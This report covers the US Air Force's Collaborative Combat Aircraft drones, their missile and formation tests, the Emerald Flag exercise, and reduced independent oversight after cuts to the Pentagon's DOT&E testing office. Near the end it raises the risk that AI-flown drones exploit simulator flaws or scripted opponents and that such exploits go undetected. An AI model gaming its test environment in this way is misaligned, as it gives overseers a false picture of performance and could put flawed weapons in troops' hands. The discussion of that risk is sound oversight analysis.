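The US Air Force is moving from single test aircraft to a fleet. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that it has ordered the first production batches of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft and wants at least 500 by 2032. By 3 December 2026, two General Atomics YFQ-42s and two Anduril YFQ-44s had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large mixed force.

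In November, drones using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42 then fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. A digital target reflects no radar and cannot be hit, so the shot could test the launch but not the end of the missile's flight.

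Emerald Flag will put the drones alongside crewed fighters in a larger operational scenario. Like the X-62A's dogfights against a crewed F-16, the exercise could expose tactics that rely on scripted opponents. It probably would not expose a faulty missile model if a computer still decides which shots hit. The Air Force would learn the most from the exercise if it predicted the result of each fight in simulation and then compared the prediction with what happened.

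Someone independent should examine such comparisons, but the Pentagon now has fewer people to do so. On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the office that reviewed the F-35 simulator. Drawing on a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Senator Warren's office (2026) says DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30.

The office's oversight list also shrank, though accounts differ on the figures. Warren's office says it fell from 265 weapons programmes to 173. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number in May 2025, before 90 programmes were removed. The drop from 265 to 173 is 92, close to the 90 removed, so Breaking Defense may have mistaken the later total for the earlier one.

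Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The services keep their own operational test agencies, so the cuts did not end testing. Speed is also a reasonable concern, since developers change AI agents faster than a long review can follow.

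GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon risked losing critical independent oversight. The office had received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, but its list included just 15 of them in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

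None of this proves that a simulator exploit has slipped through, and a full-sized office could have missed one. But a programme has little incentive to look for exploits, because they make its results look better. Finding them also takes specialists. Staff told GAO that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, and Breaking Defense reports gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Specialists in that field are best placed to judge whether a jammed radar or a missile that has lost its target would behave as the simulator predicts.
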